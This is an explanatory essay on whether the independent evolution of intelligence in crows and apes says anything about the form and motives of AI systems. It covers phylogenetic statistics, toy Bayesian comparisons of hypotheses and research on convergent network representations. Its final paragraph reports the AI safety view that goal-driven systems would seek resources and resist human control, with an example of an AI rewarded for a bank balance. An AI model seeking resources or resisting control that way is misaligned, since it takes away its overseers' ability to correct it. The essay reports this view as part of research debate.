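No test is likely to sort every case into either parallel or convergent evolution. Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two attempts to draw a sharp line between them fail, but defends a clarified version of Gould's approach, which considers a trait separately from the developmental mechanisms behind it. The trait can be new in each lineage while the mechanisms are old, and the proportion of old mechanisms can vary. Vocal learning fits this description because its learning circuit is old and its control of the voice is newer.

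### Evidence of adaptation

Repeated evolution can also support a more modest conclusion than Conway Morris's. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, argues that it is central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation. If a trait evolved in a certain environment in one lineage, biologists can use that case to explain a similar trait in a similar environment in another lineage. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, an extinct group of marine reptiles, both evolved flippers, which strongly suggests that flippers are an adaptation to swimming. Crows and apes could likewise support the idea that certain ways of life, such as searching for scattered or hidden food, favour intelligence.

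In the thesis *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation*, Currie warns that a lineage's history constrains natural selection so much that biologists cannot simply apply an explanation for one lineage to another.

Predatory marsupials, for example, have evolved dog-like skulls at least four times but, as far as anyone knows, never a cat-like skull, which has a long gap between the front teeth and the molars. One possible reason is that a newborn marsupial has to climb to its mother's pouch and grip tightly with its jaws, so its jaws develop early, which may leave less room for change. Another is that marsupial molars emerge from a single point on each side of the jaw, whereas those of other mammals emerge from several. On either explanation, the way marsupials inherited their development allowed dog-like skulls to evolve repeatedly but prevented cat-like ones. A biologist who knew only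 marsupials might conclude that predators everywhere tend to become dog-like.

### Why related species are not independent data

A similar problem arises in statistical comparisons of many species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed that such studies often treated species as independent when they were not. According to Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), his paper revolutionised this kind of research.

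Felsenstein imagined a study of brain and body size in 40 species, in two groups of 20 close relatives. One group has larger brains and larger bodies than the other, but within each group the two sizes are unrelated. An ordinary statistical test would show a significant link between brain and body size across all 40 species, but most of that link comes from a single difference between the two groups' ancestors, which their descendants inherited. Felsenstein calculated that the 40 species provide closer to three independent data points than 40.

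A standard formula expresses the same idea. Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, define the effective sample size as the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the related ones. When every pair of cases has the same correlation, it is

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of cases and *ρ* is the correlation between them, which is 0 for independent cases and 1 for perfect copies. Two lineages with a correlation of 0.5 count as 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33 cases. At that correlation, no number of lineages would count as more than two cases. The formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a lineage evolved a trait. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) applies the same concept to species, to correct studies that compare models of how traits evolve.

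Nobody has measured this correlation for intelligence in birds and mammals, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Felsenstein's model is a rough way to choose a value. In this model, a trait changes at random, and each branch of the family tree changes independently after it splits off. The correlation between two living species is the fraction of their history that they share.

The fraction of their history that birds and mammals share depends on where the history begins. They were a single lineage for the first 280 million of the 600 million years since their last common ancestor with octopuses and insects. If the history begins with that ancestor, their correlation is 280 / 600, or about 0.47, and they count as 1.36 independent cases. They count as two if it begins with the first amniotes, because they have no shared history after that point.

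Intelligence does not evolve by random drift, so these values are very approximate. They still show that shared ancestry matters more for some questions than for others. Crows and apes count as two separate trials of what can evolve from an early amniote, but as fewer than two trials of what can evolve from an early animal. Felsenstein allowed that species can count as independent if a trait responds to selection almost instantly, because its history then leaves no trace, but he doubted that this happens often.

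### Two successes and three hypotheses

A correlation doesn't specify what the lineages inherited or how it helped them. Comparing hypotheses about the inherited parts makes this clearer. Suppose that a lineage's chance of evolving intelligence like that of crows or apes follows one of these three rules:

- **General:** the chance is 0.9 in any lineage.
- **Kit-dependent:** the chance is 0.9 in a lineage that starts with certain inherited parts, and 0.1 in one that does not.
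- **Fluke:** the chance is always 0.1.

The numbers in the table are invented, but their pattern is informative. If the two lineages evolve independently once their starting parts are fixed, the chance that both succeed is the product of their separate chances. The table gives this product for each hypothesis. The last column averages the other two, for someone who thinks it equally likely that both lineages had the parts and that neither did.

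| Hypothesis | Both had the parts | Neither had the parts | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Kit-dependent | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fluke | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If both lineages had the parts, their success favours the general and kit-dependent hypotheses over fluke by 81 to 1, but it cannot distinguish between those two. If neither had the parts, their success favours the general hypothesis over the kit-dependent one by 81 to 1. If these two cases are equally likely, the probability that both lineages succeed is 0.81 under the general hypothesis and 0.41 under the kit-dependent one, which favours the general hypothesis by only about 2 to 1.

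Even a small probability that both lineages had the parts removes most of the general hypothesis's advantage. If that probability is 10%, the advantage falls from 81:1 to 9:1. If it is 90%, the advantage is about 1.1:1, which is hardly evidence.

Whether birds and mammals started with the parts needed for intelligence depends on which parts those are, and nobody knows that yet. If intelligence requires basal ganglia, a dopamine system and the main types of inhibitory neuron, both lineages almost certainly had them from the start. If it requires a fully formed sensory circuit in the pallium, the results of Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suggest that neither did. Both lineages may also have inherited some of the necessary parts and evolved others later. Since the evidence for inherited basal ganglia is stronger than the evidence for separately evolved circuits, the odds are probably better than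 even that both lineages began with something important. The odds in favor of the general hypothesis would then be less than 2 to 1.

One success in a lineage that clearly lacked the parts would favour the general hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. An octopus that matched apes on a broad set of tasks would therefore be stronger evidence than crows and apes together at even odds.

### Lineages that did not become intelligent

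The calculation so far has left out most of the data. Researchers compare crows with apes because both are clever, so the comparison was certain to contain two successes. A fair estimate must also include lineages that started with the same parts and never became intelligent in this way.

Lizards, turtles and crocodilians are three such lineages. Under the general hypothesis, the chance of these two successes and three failures is 0.9² × 0.1³, or 0.00081. Under the fluke hypothesis, it is 0.1² × 0.9³, or 0.00729. The two successes alone favor the general hypothesis by 81 to 1, but with the three failures included, the results favor fluke by 9 to 1. The failures count equally against the kit-dependent hypothesis, because all five lineages had the parts.

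The true chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The simplest estimate of it is the share of lineages that succeeded. Two successes in five lineages give an estimate of 40%, two in ten give 20%, and two in a hundred give 2%.

It is hard to determine how many lineages to count. Lizards could count as one failure to evolve high intelligence or as thousands. Felsenstein's warning against treating related species as independent applies to failures as well as successes, so two gecko species that inherited the same small brain do not count as two failures. The number of successes is also uncertain, because there is a strong case for including parrots, and some biologists would add dolphins and elephants.

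The count also depends on which parts are considered necessary. If warm-bloodedness is one of them, lizards and turtles lacked a necessary part, so their failure to evolve corvid-like or ape-like intelligence is little evidence about lineages that have every part. But pigeons, chickens and mice are warm-blooded and have not evolved it either. The chance of evolving such intelligence is therefore probably well below 0.9, even for a lineage with every part that biologists have proposed.

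The general and kit-dependent hypotheses remain hard to tell apart even if the chances of success are lower. Suppose the general hypothesis gives every lineage a 2% chance, while the kit-dependent one gives 2% to lineages with the parts and 0.2% to those without. If the shared ancestor was equally likely to have had the parts or lacked them, two successes still favour the general hypothesis by only about 2 to 1. More failures among animals with the parts would lower the estimates under both hypotheses, so biologists need to study animals that lack the parts to distinguish between them.

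Powell and Mariscal consider a similar objection about eyes. Around 70 lineages have simple eyespots but never evolved an eye with a distinct lens, far more than the number that did. They reply that this doesn't make lens eyes a fluke. Gould claimed that important outcomes would probably not recur even in thousands of replays of evolution, and a few truly independent origins in one history of life are strong evidence against that.

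An outcome can be unlikely in each lineage and still be likely to appear somewhere. If each of 100 independent lineages has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

The attractor inference is more plausible for evolution as a whole than for any one lineage. With so many lineages evolving, a few might regularly produce clever animals, even though most never become cleverer.

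### Repeatability from a given start

Evidence from parallel evolution is limited but useful. As Powell and Mariscal accept, a trait that evolves repeatedly from the same inherited parts is probably a repeatable result of starting with those parts. In isolated glacial lakes, stickleback fish have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene, *Pitx1*. A replay of evolution that began with the same fish would probably have the same result. Powell and Mariscal call this a "shallow" rewind because it goes back only a short way and leaves most of the animal's inheritance in place.

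Crows and apes share a much older common ancestor than stickleback populations do. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) notes that the classic examples of repeated evolution often involve close relatives. Blount and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, report that populations in repeated laboratory experiments often evolve in similar ways, at least if changes to the same gene count as similar. But experiments also suggest that evolutionary history matters more as lineages accumulate differences.

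Birds and mammals have been diverging for 320 million years, yet both produced animals as clever as crows and apes. This is good evidence that such intelligence can evolve repeatedly from an amniote brain. It is the right kind of evidence about what the descendants of early amniotes might have become if history had gone differently, and the shared inheritance does not weaken it for that purpose.

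For someone who wants to know what would evolve from a different beginning, the missing number is the chance that the parts would arise. Currie makes a helpful distinction here between what an outcome depends on and how probable it is. An outcome might require one particular kit and still be likely, if the kit itself is likely to evolve. Under the kit-dependent hypothesis, a lineage's overall chance of becoming intelligent is

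*0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)*

where *p* is the chance that it has the parts. If *p* is 0.5, the overall chance is 0.5. If *p* is 0.01, the overall chance is about 0.11, barely better than a fluke.

We can learn almost nothing about *p* from crows and apes, because both inherited their pallium and basal ganglia from a shared ancestor. These parts seem to have evolved only once, at the origin of the vertebrates, but that doesn't show that *p* is low. Powell and Mariscal reject the same inference about light-sensitive cells. Even if these cells evolved only once, that would not prove they were unlikely to evolve, because their descendants might have spread so widely that selection did not favor anything else evolving in their place.

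Currie also doubts that any one trait is representative of evolution in general. Even if camera eyes evolve easily from many starting points, that doesn't show that other traits do, including traits closely connected with eyes. The same applies to different parts of intelligence. Evidence that executive areas evolved separately in birds and mammals supports the claim that the evolution of these areas is repeatable, but similar claims about planning, vocal learning and gaze following each need their own evidence.

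## From evolved brains to artificial intelligence

The attractor inference applies the argument from repeated evolution to systems that did not evolve. It has five steps:

1. Several lineages evolved similar forms of cognition.
2. They did so independently, so common inheritance does not explain the similarity.
3. The similarity must therefore come from the problems the animals faced, which have few good solutions.
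4. AI systems face similar problems in training.
5. AI systems will therefore tend to reach similar forms of cognition.

People use this argument to support three conclusions. The first is that engineers can build intelligent machines at all. The second is that such machines will have a particular computational form, such as one with an executive area like those of crows and apes. The third is that they will have particular motives, such as a tendency to cooperate.

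### Whether machines can be intelligent

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolution's success should give engineers confidence. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals showed the same for AI. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out this kind of reasoning in steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it cannot be very hard for evolution. It therefore cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably do it before long.

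Shulman and Bostrom questioned whether the fact that human intelligence evolved shows that it evolves easily. Even if it arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that they had evolved. Clever animals outside the human line of descent are better evidence, because intelligent observers are not bound to find any. Shulman and Bostrom cited crows, elephants and octopuses as evidence that it is not exceedingly hard for a primitive nervous system to evolve into a brain like those animals have.

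This reasoning treats each observer as a random sample from all observers who exist. Some philosophers use a different rule, which favours hypotheses that predict more observers like us. Under that rule, intelligence is almost certainly easy to evolve, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to settling an empirical question with so little evidence.

The intelligence of crows and elephants is also not evidence that the last step, to human intelligence, is easy. No other living species has taken that step, although humans may have prevented others from doing so by taking it first. And a crow's intelligence may depend on methods that would not work on a larger scale. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess using methods that are hard to adapt to other problems.

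Evidence from animals matters much less to this question than it did in 2012. AI systems already match or surpass people at a wide range of intellectual work, and engineers built them by training networks directly, without repeating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, at a time when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶.

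### Claims about form and motives

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the most explicit case for a preferred form. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to move quickly and efficiently through water. The post calls this shape an attractor, and it calls the range of starting points from which selection leads to that shape a basin. It suggests that agency, intelligence and, more speculatively, sentience are also attractors, and that similar pressures may apply to advanced AI. One of its candidates is the set of four mental tools, including causal reasoning and imagination, that Emery and Clayton attributed to crows and apes.

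*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay in the newsletter Noetic Engines, argues that if the range of possible minds were vast, natural selection would be unlikely to keep producing minds that people find as easy to understand as those of crows and octopuses. It adds that ChatGPT also seems familiar.

Biologists who study bird brains have made similar comparisons. Fernando García-Moreno, who helped lead two of the recent studies, told Quanta Magazine that ancient people in Egypt and South America built pyramids independently because a tower would have fallen. Maria Antonietta Tosches told the magazine that intelligence has no optimal design, so the analogy may be limited.

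*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to motives. It describes cooperation as a convergent attractor and predicts that superintelligent systems descended from language models will have human values at their core.

### The effect of shared ancestry

Shared ancestry weakens the claim that intelligence evolved independently in birds and mammals. If crows and apes needed the pallium, basal ganglia and other parts they both inherited to become intelligent, we can learn little from them about systems that lack those parts.

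The Alignment Forum post accepts the general point and notes that every case of convergence depends on something further back. Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes, for example, but both are vertebrates, and invertebrates in the same conditions do not develop that shape. The post also treats inherited similarities, such as the hooves of related mammals, as weaker evidence. Applying a case of convergence to AI requires knowing what it depended on and whether AI systems have that too, which the post says is often hard to work out.

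Humans and crows both descend from the first amniotes. If the evolution of those animals' brains depended on luck, human observers were bound to find that it had happened, because they would not exist otherwise. Crows can therefore show only that the steps after the bird and mammal lineages split were not extremely unlikely.

The common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived much earlier than that of mammals and birds, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it already had a nervous system, which they say evolved only once. It may also have had some obscure genetic mechanism that later intelligence needed and that required extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations for the existence of clever animals: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily; it may have been a hard step from the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus; or the common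 ancestor may have had a brain that happened to be unusually easy to extend.

An unusually extensible brain is more plausible in the common ancestor of crows and apes than in that of octopuses and apes, because the first amniotes passed on much more of a brain than the first bilaterians did.

### Whether the inherited parts are generic

The shared ancestry of birds and mammals matters less if AI systems have equivalents of the parts both groups inherited. In that case, the success of crows and apes might be relevant to AI. AI systems do learn by adjusting connections, and many learn from rewards, using rules like the one dopamine neurons seem to follow.

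Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed a detailed view that supports this reply and builds on common descent. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume produces nothing useful until it has learned to. This learning part includes the whole pallium, the striatum and the cerebellum. Genes supply its learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning speed, much as engineers choose the design of an artificial network before training adjusts its connections. The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains built-in reflexes and drives and sends rewards to the learning part.

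In *Two subsystems*, from the same series, Byrnes proposes that the earliest vertebrates already had a simpler version of this arrangement. The cortex may even share an ancestor with the mushroom body of the fly. On this view, flexible behaviour mainly requires a much larger learning part. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the pallium and striatum, makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 77% in some parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Volume is a crude measure, though. Crocodiles and chickens have similar percentages, even though birds have far more neurons for their weight.

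An earlier post by Byrnes, *My computational framework for the brain*, describes the pallium of birds and lizards as homologous with the neocortex and equivalent to it in function. This oversimplifies the anatomy, because much of the bird pallium comes from different embryonic regions and has different excitatory neurons. But Byrnes's argument requires only that birds and mammals share a way of learning, which could persist even if the cells changed. Bastienne Zaremba, who led the study of chicken neuron types, told Quanta Magazine, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types."

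Byrnes's evidence for a single way of learning comes mostly from mammals. Areas of the neocortex that handle vision, language and planning have a broadly similar structure. The three-layered cortex in older parts of the pallium also changes gradually into the six-layered kind. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms could not blend into each other like this and still work at every stage.

Another example is pattern separation, a very generic processing step. Small, numerous neurons in the cerebellum and hippocampus each combine a few incoming signals, apparently at random, and later neurons learn which combinations are useful. Neurons in the fly's mushroom body seem to do the same. Genetically identical flies have different combinations, so genes evidently do not specify each connection.

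Pattern separation is also a reason to be cautious about using brains to predict AI. Byrnes suggests that brains mix signals at random because neurons cannot easily adjust several layers of connections at once. Artificial networks can do this with backpropagation, so they have less need for random mixing. Several kinds of brain may share pattern separation because they are made of neurons, even if intelligence does not require it.

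Other researchers reject the idea that the pallium starts out useless. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the cortex has innate, specialised circuits. Some AI researchers compare evolution to an early round of training that gives the cortex useful abilities before birth. If either group is right, birds and mammals may have inherited a less generic pallium than Byrnes thinks.

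Studies of newborn animals could help to decide between these views. The number sense of newly hatched chicks seems to favour innate circuits. Byrnes's view allows three other explanations: the experiments could be misleading, the chicks could have learned very quickly or before hatching, or the ability could depend on the brainstem. Recordings from the pallium of newly hatched chicks would help to test the brainstem explanation.

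Even if Byrnes is right, generic parts support only a vague version of the attractor inference. Frogs also have these parts, and they are not clever. The description "a large learning system steered by rewards" fits crows, apes and many AI systems, but it does not imply that AI systems will develop a three-stage sensory circuit or a separate executive area. Describing the inherited parts more loosely makes the description more likely to fit AI systems but less informative about the form AI will take.

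### What AI systems take from humans and brains

Another reply is that birds and mammals resemble each other because they face the same tasks, regardless of what they inherited. As with number neurons, AI systems could serve as a control, but only if they developed the same features without help.

Engineers have built some of these features into AI systems. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified models of real ones. The convolutional networks long used to recognise images follow an arrangement that neuroscientists found in the visual cortex of cats. The rules for learning from reward draw heavily on the psychology of animal learning. Engineers' borrowing is enough to explain why AI systems resemble brains in these ways.

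Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people planning, arguing and explaining themselves. A model trained on this writing can reproduce human patterns of thought that it might never have developed otherwise. ChatGPT's familiar manner is therefore not an independent example of convergence, as *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* suggests.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often try to make AI that reasons like people, which could produce human-like systems "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". Researchers also tend to use designs that run well on the available chips, which makes AI systems more like one another.

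In other respects, AI systems are very different from brains. Antikythera's *7 Ourselves*, a book chapter on intelligence, lists differences that neuroscientists often point out. Neurons send brief electrical spikes, whereas artificial units pass on continuous values. Backpropagation is not biologically plausible. Artificial networks often have dozens or hundreds of layers, but signals in the brain pass through only a few. If brains and AI systems shared a feature despite these differences, and the feature did not come from the AI system's design or training data, that would be good evidence that the task produced it.

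Some game-playing programs learn entirely by playing against themselves. They depend less on human data than language models do, but each masters only a narrow range of problems.

### Similar representations in different networks

Researchers have looked for such similarities mainly in how networks represent pictures and text. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. For example, it might produce similar lists for pictures of a crow and a raven, and a very different list for a picture of a truck. Two networks have similar representations if the same pictures or sentences have similar lists within each network, even if the numbers differ between the two networks.

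Huh and colleagues propose that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this model "platonic", after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that performed badly.

They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for the captions with a language model and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its sets overlapped with those of the vision models.

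The overlap reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ten neighbours for each picture, this means that an average of 1.6 were the same. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated representations would score on average

*k / (n − 1)*

Here *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of pictures. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 pictures, the chance score is about 0.01. Choosing the best match among many layers raises it somewhat, but 0.16 is still well above it. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

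"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why representations might converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations suit all of them, much as adding traits left fewer solutions in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, especially in large networks.

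Huh and colleagues also show how convergence could work in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. If it learns perfectly, the similarity that it assigns to two things, *a* and *b*, is, apart from a constant,

*log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]*

*P(a, b)* is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together, and *P(a)* and *P(b)* are their separate probabilities. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, and its logarithm is about 1.6. If they occurred together only by chance, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

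If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these ratios would be the same for pictures and words, and a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not match so neatly. A belief in free speech, for example, is hard to show in a picture, and a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions led to greater agreement between the networks, as their theory predicts.

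This supports a limited attractor inference, that different systems that learn from the same world may come to represent the same things as similar. But people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so some of the shared structure may reflect what people notice and choose to describe.

### Corrections and criticisms

Gröger and colleagues found that some common measures exaggerate the similarity of large networks. One of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. It gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises as their lists of numbers become longer relative to the number of pictures. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance.

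To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures. They used the resulting scores to set a threshold, *τ*, that unrelated data would rarely exceed. When the highest possible score is 1, they convert the original score, *s*, to

*(s − τ) / (1 − τ)*

and count anything below the threshold as zero. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17.

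They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart those things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is not simply between local and overall similarity.

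Shared design may explain part of the similarity between models, as shared ancestry does for animals. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The average similarity was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained models with random connections. The paper concludes that training made the models less alike. The scores use CKA, so the high figure for untrained models may be partly the kind of artefact that Gröger and colleagues describe.

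The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks can evidently represent a problem in similar ways without solving it the same way. Likewise, crow and monkey neurons represent numbers similarly, but the two animals may use those representations differently.

Researchers also disagree about what the results mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meaning, but argues that they cannot be converging on reality, because reality is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for evidence of how a system uses its representations in a task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds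 no consensus on what the representations converge on. After the corrections, "overwhelming" is too strong for anything beyond agreement about neighbours.

### Comparing networks with brains

Huh and colleagues think networks resemble brains because both have to extract the structure of images, sounds and language. The early layers of many vision networks, for example, respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the platonic hypothesis predicts that if larger and more capable models approach a representation that brains share, they should also resemble brains more closely.

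A close match between artificial networks and human brains would still be ambiguous. Huh and colleagues cite research showing that a network's training data strongly affect how well it matches a brain. They also note that engineers train vision networks on tasks that evolution shaped human vision to do, such as recognising and separating objects. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) looks for a common geometry in brain scans by rotating one person's representations onto another's, without using matching images to learn the rotation. But all people inherit the same kind of brain, so agreement between them cannot separate the effects of inheritance from those of the task.

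Bird brains would provide a better test. Researchers could train a network on what a pigeon sees, without human captions, and compare it with both the pigeon's DVR and a monkey's neocortex. Features the two brains shared but the network lacked would suggest inheritance or the limits of neurons. Niklas Kempynck, who helped lead the study of enhancers, told Quanta Magazine that he would be curious to see AI built "from a bird perspective".

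### Whether motives converge

The case for convergent motives is weaker than the case for a convergent form. Byrnes argues that motives ultimately come from the brainstem and hypothalamus, not from the parts of the brain that learn. A squirrel's brain might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward high status, even if both animals learn in much the same way. Since Byrnes traces these regions back to the earliest vertebrates, crows and apes may share a drive because they inherited it from their common ancestor.

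AI systems do not share the ancestry of birds and mammals, and their developers can reward whatever they like. Byrnes gives the example of an AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance, a drive that no animal has. Byrnes also argues that intelligence does not require human social instincts, because some people with sociopathic traits understand the world and plan well but have very different social motives from most people.

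Corvids are not strong evidence for cooperation either. Western scrub jays, for example, use their intelligence partly to steal food and partly to protect their own from thieves. The Effective Altruism Forum post's claim that language models absorb human values from text is more plausible. But this would be another kind of inheritance, from people to machines, and developers could weaken it by training a model further with different rewards.

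A different argument for shared motives is based on what is useful to an agent with goals. Many AI safety researchers expect systems with very different goals to seek resources and resist human control, because both would help them achieve almost any goal. Byrnes uses this idea, called instrumental convergence, to explain why an AI that wanted only to increase a bank balance could become dangerous. The shared ancestry of crows and apes neither supports nor weakens this argument.
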